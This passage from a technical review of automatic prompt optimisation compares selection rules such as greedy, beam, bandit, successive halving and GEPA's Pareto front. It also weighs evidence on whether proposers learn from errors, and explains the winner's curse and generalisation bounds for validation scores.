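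### Greedy replacement and beam search

The simplest rule keeps one prompt and replaces it whenever a candidate scores higher. Chen uses this greedy rule in a deliberately plain optimiser, which scores every candidate on the same 15 to 50 validation examples. Using the same examples makes the comparison fairer, because every prompt is tested on the hard ones.

The rule still makes many mistakes on small sets. Suppose a candidate changes the outcome on eight of the company's 50 messages. If it is really no better than the current prompt, each change is as likely to be a new error as a fix, and the candidate still scores higher 36% of the time. If each change has only a 40% chance of being a fix, the candidate does harm on average but still scores higher 17% of the time. These lucky wins also inflate the final prompt's score.

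Greedy selection can also get stuck if the proposer always edits the current winner. In one of GEPA's test runs, the greedy version found a single improvement, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several prompts. ProTeGi, for example, keeps four of 32 candidates in each round. Pryzant and colleagues compared this with greedy search and with writing all the candidates at once, using the same number of API calls for each. On jailbreak detection, beam search reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for greedy search and 0.80 for the single batch. On political lies, it reached 0.67 and both alternatives reached 0.63. On sarcasm, the three were within 0.03 of each other.

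GEPA reports the opposite order from a test of both rules in its own optimiser. Averaged over four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, greedy selection improved on the seed prompts by 6.1 points and a beam of four by 5.1. Neither experiment is large enough to settle which rule is better. The beam may have done worse because the four prompts with the highest average scores are often closely related, so they may contain only one idea.

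### Spending more rollouts on promising candidates

Scoring 32 candidates on 50 messages takes 1,600 rollouts per round, and many of those go to prompts that are plainly bad after the first ten messages. Deciding how to allocate the rollouts is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each prompt corresponds to a machine, and running it on one message corresponds to a pull.

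ProTeGi mainly uses a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which always tests the prompt that could most plausibly turn out to be good. *C-MOP* (2026), a more recent optimiser that also fills a beam this way, gives a formula equivalent to

$$U_p = a_p + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{t_p}}$$

Here $a_p$ is the prompt's accuracy so far, $t_p$ is the number of times it has been tested, and $T$ is the total number of tests across all prompts. The exploration weight $w$ controls how strongly the rule favours prompts with few tests. Suppose one prompt got 8 of 10 messages right and another got 3 of 4. With $w = 0.5$, their bounds are 1.06 and 1.16, so the next test goes to the second prompt even though its accuracy is lower.

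Shi and colleagues object that UCB was designed for a different problem. It aims to maximise the total reward collected while learning, so it keeps testing options that have already scored well. In a prompt search, only the quality of the final prompt matters, and finding the best option in this setting is known as best-arm identification. Their framework, TRIPLE, uses algorithms made for that purpose, such as successive halving, which tests all candidates equally, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors.

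Pryzant and colleagues expected successive halving to beat upper confidence bound (UCB) selection, but found the reverse. With 25 evaluations per prompt, UCB scored 0.83 on detecting jailbreaks and 0.66 on detecting lies, successive halving scored 0.82 and 0.64, and splitting the evaluations evenly scored 0.77 and 0.59. With 50 per prompt, UCB's lead over halving grew. In the TRIPLE experiments, which used GPT-3.5 and chose from 30 prompts with only 150 evaluations in total, halving on average beat UCB by 5% and an even split by 15%.

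The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. ProTeGi needs four good prompts per round, while TRIPLE needs one. Pryzant and colleagues also set the exploration weight to 2, which they call relatively high, so their UCB probably gave fewer evaluations to prompts that had already scored well than the standard version would have. TRIPLE has better evidence for picking a single prompt with few evaluations, since it used 12 tasks and 20 repetitions, compared with ProTeGi's two tasks and three repetitions. But TRIPLE excluded tasks on which all prompts performed about the same, and at 30 evaluations per prompt all the methods did about equally well. A company that can run 50 evaluations of each candidate may gain little from a more sophisticated selection rule.

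These rules need at least one test per prompt, so none of them works when there are more prompts than evaluations. Shi and colleagues address this using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One variant groups similar prompts and looks for the best group first. Another trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding, so testing one prompt also helps estimate the scores of similar prompts. With 150 prompts and 100 evaluations on GPT-3.5, the predictive variant beat two earlier embedding methods by 28% and 45% on average. Zhang and colleagues also fit a predictive model to numerical representations of prompts, and use its uncertainty to decide what to test next.

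### Successive halving step by step

Suppose the company has 160 labelled validation messages and 32 candidates. It can start with ten messages and double that number each time it halves the number of candidates. Each round keeps the earlier messages and adds new ones, so the company only has to test the remaining candidates on the new messages.

| Round | Candidates | Messages per candidate so far | New evaluations |
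|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 160 |

The total is 960 evaluations, 81% fewer than the 5,120 needed to test all 32 candidates on all 160 messages. The company still compares the two finalists on the full set.

The main risk of discarding the best candidate is in the first round. Suppose its true accuracy is 90% and the other 31 candidates have 80%. About one time in five, the best candidate gets eight of the ten messages right, the same as a typical rival. It then ties with many others for the last places and is eliminated more often than not. If it gets seven or fewer right, it is almost certainly eliminated. Overall, the first round discards the best candidate about 19% of the time if every answer is an independent draw, and the later rounds add some risk. The risk is higher if the best candidate is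 ahead by less than ten points.

Halving also disadvantages prompts that do especially well on rare cases. If none of the first ten messages is a fraud report, a prompt with an excellent rule for fraud gets no credit for it, and if the rule makes it get one ordinary message wrong, it may be eliminated before the first fraud report appears. Because the examples are nested, every candidate is scored on the same unrepresentative ten. The company could reduce this problem by including each important kind of case in the opening messages.

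TRIPLE's version eliminates prompts on less evidence. It divides its evaluations equally among the rounds, so with 30 prompts and 150 evaluations it runs five rounds of 30 and drops half the prompts after testing each on a single example. It still beats spreading the evaluations evenly, but more because five examples per prompt provide little information than because halving is safe.

### MIPRO's model of combinations

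The candidates so far have been individual prompts, but MIPRO chooses an instruction and a set of demonstrations for every model call in a program. A program with two calls and ten options for each of the four choices has 10,000 possible combinations.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues use a tree-structured Parzen estimator as MIPRO's Bayesian model. The estimator divides past trials into high scorers and the rest, and favours options more common among the high scorers. For example, if an instruction for choosing the queue appears in five of the ten best trials but only three of the other 30, it is five times as common among the high scorers, and the estimator will pick it more often. MIPRO's version also models choices jointly, so it can learn that an instruction works well only with certain demonstrations.

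Each trial runs one combination on a small random batch, so any single score is unreliable. But the same instruction appears in many trials, and the estimator can pool their results. At regular intervals, MIPRO takes the combination with the highest average score so far and runs it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored best in these full evaluations, so no combination is selected because of a lucky score on one small batch.

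The estimator's own contribution is less clear. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used it only to choose demonstrations, it scored 77.4% on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 75.4% for picking sets at random and keeping the best. It was 0.4 points ahead on both HotpotQA and HoVer, which involves finding documents to check a claim, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### GEPA's Pareto front

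All of these rules rank candidates by their average score, which can hide that a prompt does well on particular examples. *GEPA* describes a rule that uses the scores on each example separately. The table shows results for four prompts on five of the company's validation messages, where 1 means the message was assigned to the correct queue.

| Prompt | Double charge | Late parcel | Login failure | App crash | Fraud report | Average |
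|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Greedy selection keeps A, and a beam of two keeps A and D. For each message, GEPA first lists every prompt with the top score. All four prompts appear on at least one list. It then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every message and better on at least one. A dominates B and D, but not C, because only C gets the fraud report right. The Pareto front is therefore A and C.

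GEPA picks the next prompt to edit at random from the front, with probability proportional to the number of messages on which each prompt has the top score. A has the top score on four messages and C on two, so GEPA picks A two times in three and C one time in three. When the proposer edits C, it may be able to keep the rule that handles fraud and repair the rest. GEPA uses the front only to choose which prompts to edit. At the end of the search, it returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set, so it would never return C itself.

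*optimize_anything* (2026), which applies GEPA to other kinds of text, argues that a proposer that sees only the top average "tries to improve everything at once". The method can also build the front from several metrics instead of several examples. The company could then keep its best prompt for catching fraud alongside its best prompt for overall accuracy. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) combines this idea with bandits. On two sets of news summaries, methods that drop weak prompts during testing generally found better fronts than testing all prompts equally with the same budget.

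The direct evidence for Pareto selection comes from GEPA's comparison with greedy selection on Qwen3 8B. Pareto selection improved on the seed prompts by 12.4 points, about twice as much as greedy selection did, and was ahead on all four tasks by four to eight points. However, one lucky output can put a prompt on the Pareto front. If C's success on the fraud report was a lucky guess, the proposer will spend a third of its turns on a poor prompt.

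Chen's plain greedy optimiser, however, tied with GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini. Both averaged 61.1% over six benchmarks, though in single runs and with large differences in both directions on individual tasks. This result is consistent with GEPA's comparison because Chen's proposer writes every candidate afresh from randomly chosen examples and never edits the current winner, so greedy selection can't leave it stuck refining one prompt. Pareto selection seems to solve a problem that arises when new prompts are made by editing old ones.

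### Gates that reject harmful edits

Before running an edited prompt on the full validation set, GEPA compares it with its parent on a small batch, often of three examples, and discards the edit if the score doesn't rise. This saves many rollouts, but passing is weak evidence that the edit helps more generally, because the proposer wrote it to fix failures on those same examples.

*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) followed 458 edits that had passed a three-example gate in searches on mathematics and instruction following. On the full validation set, 233 scored higher than their parent prompts, 54 scored the same and 171 scored lower. The size of the gain on three examples barely predicted the gain on the full set (correlation 0.08), partly because a gain on three examples can't vary much. These results don't show how useful the gate is, because nobody ran the rejected edits on the full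 set, and those may have done much worse.

GRACE, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, developed, uses a stricter gate. At each step the proposer sees three successes along with three failures, and has to fix the failures without losing what made the successes work. The new prompt then replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the whole validation set:

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \{p_t,\, c_t\}} V(p)$$

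where $c_t$ is the new candidate. This is greedy replacement, with the same risk of getting stuck, so GRACE adds a way out. After five rejections in a row, the proposer shortens the current prompt, merging repeated advice and turning narrow rules into general ones. The shortened prompt skips the gate and becomes the new starting point even if it scores worse. For the support company, this might turn six separate rules about refunds into one.

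With DeepSeek-V3 as the task model, GRACE averaged 94.1% on five difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 89.4% for the next best optimiser. It wrote at most 80 prompts, while the others wrote about 300. The scores are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because each is the best test result among the prompts with the highest validation scores. The comparison tests GRACE as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

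SkillOpt, an optimiser tested in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), accepts an edit only if it beats the best score so far on a held-out set. It stores rejected edits in a buffer that makes the proposer less likely to repeat them.

### Choosing from the search history

The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* doesn't have to follow a fixed rule. During the search, it can get a candidate's average validation score but can't see the individual answers. In its last turn, it reviews all the scores and its notes, then picks a prompt or writes a new one.

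After the agent had tried 16 candidates in a run on competition mathematics, the simple starting prompt was still among the best on validation. The agent had noted that extra advice on particular kinds of problem raised training scores but lowered validation scores. So it took the strengths of the candidate with the best training score, added a few targeted fixes, and submitted the resulting prompt without validating it. This prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The paper suggests that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than validation scores alone.

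The result doesn't support that conclusion. The 150 examples are 30 problems from AIME 2025 that the task model answered five times each, and the gap is 78 correct answers against 74. Even if all 150 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points, more than twice the gap. The result also comes from a single run, which the paper presents as an illustration.

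It also wasn't really a test of selection, because the winning prompt wasn't among the candidates that the validation scores had ranked. The agent may just have written a better prompt on its seventeenth attempt. Testing its judgement would require giving it a fixed set of candidates, letting it choose one using the history, and comparing that choice with the top validation scorer over many runs and many more problems. Selection by the agent is plausible for small validation sets, where average scores are noisy and a record of why prompts failed could add a good deal of information.

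## Whether the proposer learns from the errors it sees

ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA use model calls to write feedback, assuming that a description of the task model's errors helps the proposer improve the prompt. These methods often find better prompts, but that doesn't confirm the assumption, because a capable model may write good general advice whatever errors it has read. Several research groups have tested the assumption by corrupting or removing the feedback and checking whether the resulting prompts get worse.

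### The gradient analogy as a testable claim

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, took the analogy with ordinary training literally enough to test it. Their "gradient hypothesis" is that a language model's feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. Write $\hat y$ for the task model's answer and $\mathcal{L}$ for its evaluation. Asking how the answer should change corresponds to $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \hat y$, and asking how the prompt $p$ should change to bring that about corresponds to

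$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat y}$$

Rewriting the prompt is then the step $p' = p - \alpha\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p$, although nothing in the text corresponds to the step size $\alpha$. If the hypothesis holds, incorrect labels should push the prompt in the wrong direction and lower its test accuracy. Many passes over a small training set should also cause memorisation, as in ordinary training.

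Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both proposer and task model on three tasks: GPQA Diamond (198 expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is lying), and Multistep Arithmetic (arithmetic with invented operators). Each run started from a short prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and made ten updates, each based on three of 30 training questions. In unvalidated runs, every new prompt replaced the old one. In validated runs, the proposer wrote three candidates per update, and the best one replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions.

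In the wrong-label condition, the feedback replaced the correct answer with the next option in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and the true answer plus a random number from −10 to 10 in arithmetic. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout, so a proposer that learned from labels could have learned the wrong ones. Another condition left the correct answer out of the feedback. In two more, the proposer saw no task data and had to rephrase the prompt in one and improve it in the other.

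### What happened with wrong labels

Wrong labels caused no significant loss on any task, but the comparisons could have missed one. With 30 unvalidated runs per condition, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, which Melcer and colleagues set at 0.8 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the chance falls to a little over a third. The validated comparisons had only five runs per condition and a 12% chance of detecting even the large effect, so they provide almost no evidence either way. This gap is serious because most optimisers in practical use validate their candidates.

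The unvalidated results also weakly suggest that wrong labels do some harm. With the three-call procedure that imitates a gradient, all three tasks showed a slight loss, with p-values of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.26. Combining them would give about 0.12, which is still weak evidence. When the proposer wrote the new prompt in one call, the p-values were 0.87, 0.40 and 0.68, and the results showed no such pattern. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to do large damage on these tasks, but a modest loss is quite possible.

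Removing the labels did make results worse on Web of Lies, with both the three-call and the one-call procedure. Having no labels was worse than having wrong ones, probably because Claude answered "unknown" too often on these puzzles. If a label gives a definite answer, even a wrong one, "unknown" still counts as an error, so the proposer tells the model to keep working. Without a label, the proposer has less evidence that "unknown" is wrong.

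This fits the explanation that Melcer and colleagues favour. They think the prompts mostly gain instructions about format and general method, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown", or be brief enough to stay within the length limit. The prompts rarely include a lesson from any particular question.

The proposer can give some of that advice without data. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any questions raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, while asking it to rephrase the prompt had no effect. On Web of Lies, the request to improve probably made the prompt worse (the one-sided p-value for an improvement was 0.9995). Feedback from real runs did much better there, and it also beat the data-free request on Multistep Arithmetic. So the proposer did learn something from the runs, even though it didn't depend much on correct labels.

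The memorisation test also gave evidence against the analogy. After ten passes over the 30 training questions, accuracy on those questions was about the same as after one pass. When the labels were wrong, optimisation didn't produce prompts that reproduced them. Each condition had only five runs, but memorisation would have been easy to spot. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a modern model writes a fairly complete prompt at the first step, leaving little for later steps to add.

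Drawing more candidates helped more than the direction of any single step, whereas a true gradient step would not need several attempts. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, validated selection with one candidate per update did not do significantly better than accepting every prompt ($p = 0.44$), but with five candidates it did ($p = 0.0014$).

### A false rule that raised the score

A proposer can improve a prompt by drawing the wrong lesson, as happened with one of the best Web of Lies prompts. The feedback in that run came from a critic, a second model that graded answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. The critic replied that all three were telling the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The proposer inferred from this that the puzzles always have definite answers and put that in the prompt in capital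 letters.

The rule is false, but it raises accuracy because "unknown" is seldom correct. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, and this one clearly affected accuracy. When given true labels, the proposer usually wrote a more accurate rule, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude often followed that rule only partly and gave up anyway, so it helped less than the false one. The proposer had correctly learned from the labels that "unknown" is sometimes right, but this made the prompt less effective.

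### Older evidence from GPT-4

Ma and colleagues had raised similar doubts in 2024, with GPT-4 as proposer and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B as task models. Before sampling errors to show GPT-4, they flipped the task model's recorded predictions but kept the labels, so correct answers looked wrong and vice versa. With Llama 2, on three of four tasks, the resulting prompts did about as well as prompts based on real errors. They did slightly worse on the fourth, counting objects. GPT-4's diagnoses were similar whichever errors it read, and it repeated them from one step to the next.

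When Ma and colleagues gave all the methods the same starting prompts and search strategy, APE-style paraphrasing matched the reflective methods on many tasks. Their curves show the best of three runs, so small differences between methods mean little. They also found that a sensible diagnosis often led to a poor prompt, partly because the task model didn't follow GPT-4's new instructions as expected. Models now follow instructions much better than Llama 2 did, so this is probably less of a problem today.

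### A defect that GEPA never found

A search can fail to improve even when its feedback is correct, and wrong feedback does not always harm it. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, starting from a seed prompt supplied by GEPA's developers. The task model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its hidden reasoning turned off. Accuracy on the test set fell from 23.81% to 13.50%.

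The seed prompt specifies a step-by-step solution in JSON, a text format with named fields, and lists the field `final_answer` before `solution_pad`. A language model writes from left to right, so Qwen had to give its answer before working through the problem. Swapping the two fields by hand, without any search, raised accuracy to 85.59%.

GEPA's proposer saw the failed outputs in full, but they obscured the cause of the errors, which was that the answer field came before the reasoning. In one illustration, the model gives the answer 8 and then writes that 2 times 3 is 8. This looks like bad arithmetic, but the model is justifying a guess. The proposer responded with advice on arithmetic, percentages and the meaning of "round trip", and it kept the field order in every round. The seed prompt also includes a warning that any deviation from the format will cause an error, which may have discouraged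 the proposer from changing it.

Each search used a single random seed, so the ten-point drop is less certain than the failure to improve. With GPT-4o-mini as proposer, GEPA ended at 23.43%, almost exactly where it started. It also failed to improve a minimal seed prompt whose only field was `final_answer`, which left the model no room to show its working.

Liu, Xia and colleagues' own method, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the defective seed. It uses one model call to propose causes for the errors and another to rewrite the prompt for each cause, then tests the rewrites on a small batch. However, the first call mostly picks causes from a hand-written list, and the first item on that list is an output format that requires the answer before the reasoning. Without the list, VISTA scored 22.97%. The proposer could easily fix the defect once somebody had named it, so the hard part in this experiment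 was finding the right cause. The experiment doesn't show that VISTA would find a cause missing from its list.

GEPA can recover from a bad starting prompt. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) started several optimisers from deliberately weak prompts, such as one that tells the model to refuse to answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both proposer and task model, GEPA raised GSM8K accuracy from 32.6% to 96.8%. It raised the average over seven benchmarks from 31.1% to 70.9%, while MIPROv2 averaged only 44.0%.

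A strong proposer isn't always enough, though. With Sonnet 4.5 still writing the prompts, GEPA raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 17.0% to 90.0% on GSM8K, but Qwen3 32B only from 15.0% to 35.4%. Liu, Tang and colleagues trace the Qwen result to an output-format mismatch that GEPA only partly fixed. Their optimiser, which sorts all the training errors into a few patterns before rewriting the prompt, reached 91.4%. GEPA reads only a few errors at a time, which makes a systematic format problem easier to mistake for unrelated errors.

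These recoveries are also weaker evidence of learning from errors than they look, because a proposer could see what is wrong with "Refuse to answer" and correct it without seeing any failed outputs. By contrast, the order of two JSON fields looks harmless unless the reader thinks about how the task model generates text.

### Which edits go with better scores

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in logs of 19,803 prompt revisions from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, covering five task models and 11 benchmarks. For each revision, they recorded the change in accuracy on a fixed set of questions. For the main analysis, GPT-4o rated the prompts on features such as clarity, redundant information and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning.

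Let $Y_i$ be the change in accuracy after revision $i$, and let $T_i$ be 1 if the revision raised a given feature and 0 otherwise. Gong and Wen took the weighted average change among revisions that raised the feature, $\bar Y_1$, and subtracted the weighted average among the rest, $\bar Y_0$:

$$\Delta = \bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0, \qquad \bar Y_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i = t} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i = t} w_i}$$

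The weights $w_i$ make the two groups of revisions similar in their starting prompts, task models and other recorded conditions. Across 60 combinations of feature and task type, 11 associations passed the 5% significance threshold, compared with about three expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests, both on "sequential" tasks. Revisions that added redundant information had accuracy changes 6.0 points lower than those that did not, while revisions that added self-monitoring instructions had changes 6.2 points higher. Gong and Wen list two datasets under sequential tasks but note elsewhere that the evidence comes from only one, which involves joining the last letters of words.

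They also ran a separate set of 15 tests on particular phrases in the inserted text. General directives such as "make sure to" were associated with results 10.3 points worse in mathematics, and requests to be brief with results 8.3 points worse in logic. The mathematics figure comes mostly from MultiArith. On GSM8K, the unadjusted difference was only 1.9 points, based on 14 revisions. Average accuracy on the mathematics tasks was already 97% before the edits, so an edit could lower it a lot but raise it only slightly.

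The data are observational, so these associations may not be effects of the edits. An optimiser tends to add directives after a prompt has failed, so a directive may be a sign that the prompt was already doing badly rather than the cause of the poor result. Revisions also change several things at once. The 60 tests cover only the 2,095 revisions from MIPROv2, and Gong and Wen used the other 17,708 for a rougher check on the direction of some patterns. MIPRO-style proposers work from successful runs and summaries of the data, so the main analysis can't show whether a proposer learns from failures. It gives some reason to doubt that the same general advice suits every task.

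### Prior knowledge or lessons from failures

The most direct comparison is *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), which kept one GEPA-like search fixed and varied what the proposer saw. Qwen3.5-9B, with its hidden reasoning turned off, was both proposer and task model. In the "blind" condition, the proposer saw only the current prompt and a description of the task, and the program tested its candidates on three examples before full validation. In the other two conditions, the proposer saw either a random mix of results or only failures. The figures below are test accuracy in per cent.

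| Dataset | Seed | Blind | Random mix | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math (competition and symbolic maths) | 34.0 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 62.7 | 68.2 | 62.9 | 70.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 37.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 30.0 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 32.3 |
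| Average | 45.9 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 53.9 |

Failures-only proposals had the best average, but only because of LiveBench-Math. Without that dataset, they average 50.4% and blind proposals average 51.4%. Each figure comes from a single search, so differences of a few points may be noise. On HotpotQA, the blind and failures-only searches both kept the seed prompt. The 21-point advantage on LiveBench-Math is too large to dismiss as noise. Zhou and Cheng didn't establish what the new prompts had changed, though, so part of that advantage could come from finishing within the length limit or writing answers in the required form.

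Other results suggest that better feedback often adds little. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, gave GPT-5 a record of which answers each revision had fixed or broken. In an exploratory test, this made outcomes more stable but didn't raise test accuracy. Chen's plain optimiser, which never repairs earlier prompts, also tied with GEPA.

The evidence that proposers learn from failures is strongest on tasks with conventions they couldn't guess. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Claude Opus 4.8 used GEPA to write prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. Much of the gain seems to come from rules about the grader's preferred form, such as exact values instead of decimals and a particular format for multiple-choice letters, which mathematical knowledge wouldn't reveal.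 In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, the agent counted wordy answers on HotpotQA and learned from this to ask for the "minimum phrase", and accuracy reached 66.0%.

Such cases are compatible with the wrong-label experiment. A wrong answer usually has the right form, so a proposer can learn from it how long an answer should be or how to write a fraction, though not which answer belongs to which question. The experiment is therefore evidence against learning the content of the labels on those three tasks, but not against learning conventions from the examples.

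The proposer's prior knowledge probably explains most of the gain when the task model has the necessary ability and only needs better working habits. The data-free improvement on GPQA in Melcer and colleagues' experiment fits this, as do the blind proposals on IFBench. Learning from failures seems to matter more on Web of Lies and LiveBench-Math, because the task model makes a recurrent mistake there that the task description doesn't reveal. If the task model lacks the facts, neither prior knowledge nor learning from failures is likely to help much. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) compared six ways of optimising prompts on 190 very hard questions, and all six tied. It recommends retrieving documents or using a larger model for such tasks.

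The support company's task depends heavily on local conventions. A proposer that had seen no data could still suggest reading the whole message before choosing a queue, but it would need the labels to learn that a refund request caused by a late parcel belongs to billing. None of Melcer and colleagues' tasks has arbitrary rules like this, so the company shouldn't assume that wrong labels would be harmless. To check, it could shuffle the labels on its 20 training messages, keep the validation labels unchanged, and repeat the search a few times. If the resulting prompts sort new messages as well as the prompts found with the original labels, the proposer was probably relying on general advice, and correcting the training labels more carefully would help little.

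## Why the winning prompt's validation score is too high

The search keeps the prompt with the highest validation score, and that prompt tends to have been lucky on the validation messages. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if every label is correct and the messages are a fair sample. This holds whether the proposer learned from errors or just wrote good general advice. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It produces the first bracketed term in the support company's identity, $V - S_D$, which was seven points for the winning prompt.

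### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose the company tests 100 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70%, each on its own random sample of 50 messages. The standard error of one score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best score should be near 70 + 2.5 × 6.5 = 86%. (An exact calculation, which allows only whole numbers of correct answers, gives 85%.) The company would see a prompt 16 points better than average, although all 100 are equally good.

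The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of prompts and messages, using the same normal approximation.

| Prompts tested | 50 messages | 200 messages | 800 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| 100 | 86% | 78% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 81% | 75% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidate prompts. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled messages, so halving it requires four times as many.

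In a real search, the inflation is usually smaller than this, partly because the company scores every candidate on the same messages. An easy set of messages raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one prompt to win. Only messages that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong can separate them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts' scores and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, the inflation from picking the best is

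$$\kappa_K\, \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Two unrelated prompts with 70% accuracy would disagree, with one right and the other wrong, on 42% of messages. If they disagree on only 10%, the correlation $\rho$ is about 0.76, and the expected inflation falls from 16 points to 8.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how large that part is. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and each score adds an independent error of size $\sigma$, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

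$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $s$ = 3 points and $\sigma$ = 6.5 points, $h^2$ is about 0.18. The best of 100 prompts would then score 18 points above the average, with 3 of those points real and 15 due to luck.

Greedy replacement creates the same bias even with a single candidate, because some harmful edits pass. Suppose an edit makes the prompt 5 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. In the 16% of cases where the edited prompt still scores higher, the comparison overstates the edit's effect by 7.6 points on average, so the company records an average gain of 2.6 points.

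### A guarantee for prompts fixed in advance

These averages depend on the candidates' true accuracies, which the company doesn't know. A generalisation bound avoids this by giving a margin that the inflation will exceed only with some small probability $\delta$, whatever the accuracies are. For one prompt chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big[V(p) - S_D(p) > \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

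With $K$ prompts, the chance that at least one of them exceeds the margin is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $K e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin that covers all $K$ prompts at once, including the winner:

$$V(p) - S_D(p) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 100 prompts, 50 messages and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 28 points. If the winner scores 92%, the company can be 95% confident that its accuracy on the source stream is at least 64%. A 5-point margin would take about 1,520 labelled messages. The margin grows slowly with the number of prompts tested, from 17 points for a single prompt chosen in advance to 35 points for 10,000 prompts.

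### Why later rounds need a larger margin

The bound requires a list of prompts written before anyone has seen a validation result. APE meets this condition by default because it generates all its candidates in one batch. In OPRO or GEPA, the prompts in the second round depend on the validation scores from the first, so the list has to include every prompt that the search could have written under any set of scores.

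That list can be very long. Suppose the proposer writes five candidates in each of 20 rounds and is told only which one won, if any, so each round has six possible outcomes. Even if the proposer always gives the same reply to the same input, the search could produce about $6^{20}$, or 3.7 million billion, different prompts, of which the company sees 100. Using this number for $K$ raises the margin from 28 points to 62, and a 5-point margin would take about 7,800 messages. A proposer given exact scores, or the validation messages themselves, could produce many more prompts.

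One remedy is to limit how much information about the validation set reaches the search. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposed a "reusable holdout", run by an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each prompt the search tests, the algorithm compares the prompt's average scores on the training and validation sets. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the validation messages. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the validation average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

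The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the information the search receives. Dwork and colleagues express the limit as $2B/(\sigma n)$, where $B$ is the budget and $\sigma$ now stands for the amount of noise. Smaller values give more protection. With 50 messages, a budget of 10 and noise of 0.05, the value is 8, which lets one message change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000. Reducing the value to 0.1 would take 4,000 messages. The budget also limits how many misleading prompts the method can withstand, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts this number at roughly the square of the holdout's size. The method therefore suits organisations with thousands of labels rather than the company, which has 50.

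### A bound based on the prompt's probability

Another bound holds however many rounds the search runs. Before seeing the validation data, the company chooses a probability distribution $P$ over all possible prompts, for example the probability that a particular language model would write each one. It then gives each prompt a share $\delta P(p)$ of the permitted failure probability. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the same argument as before gives

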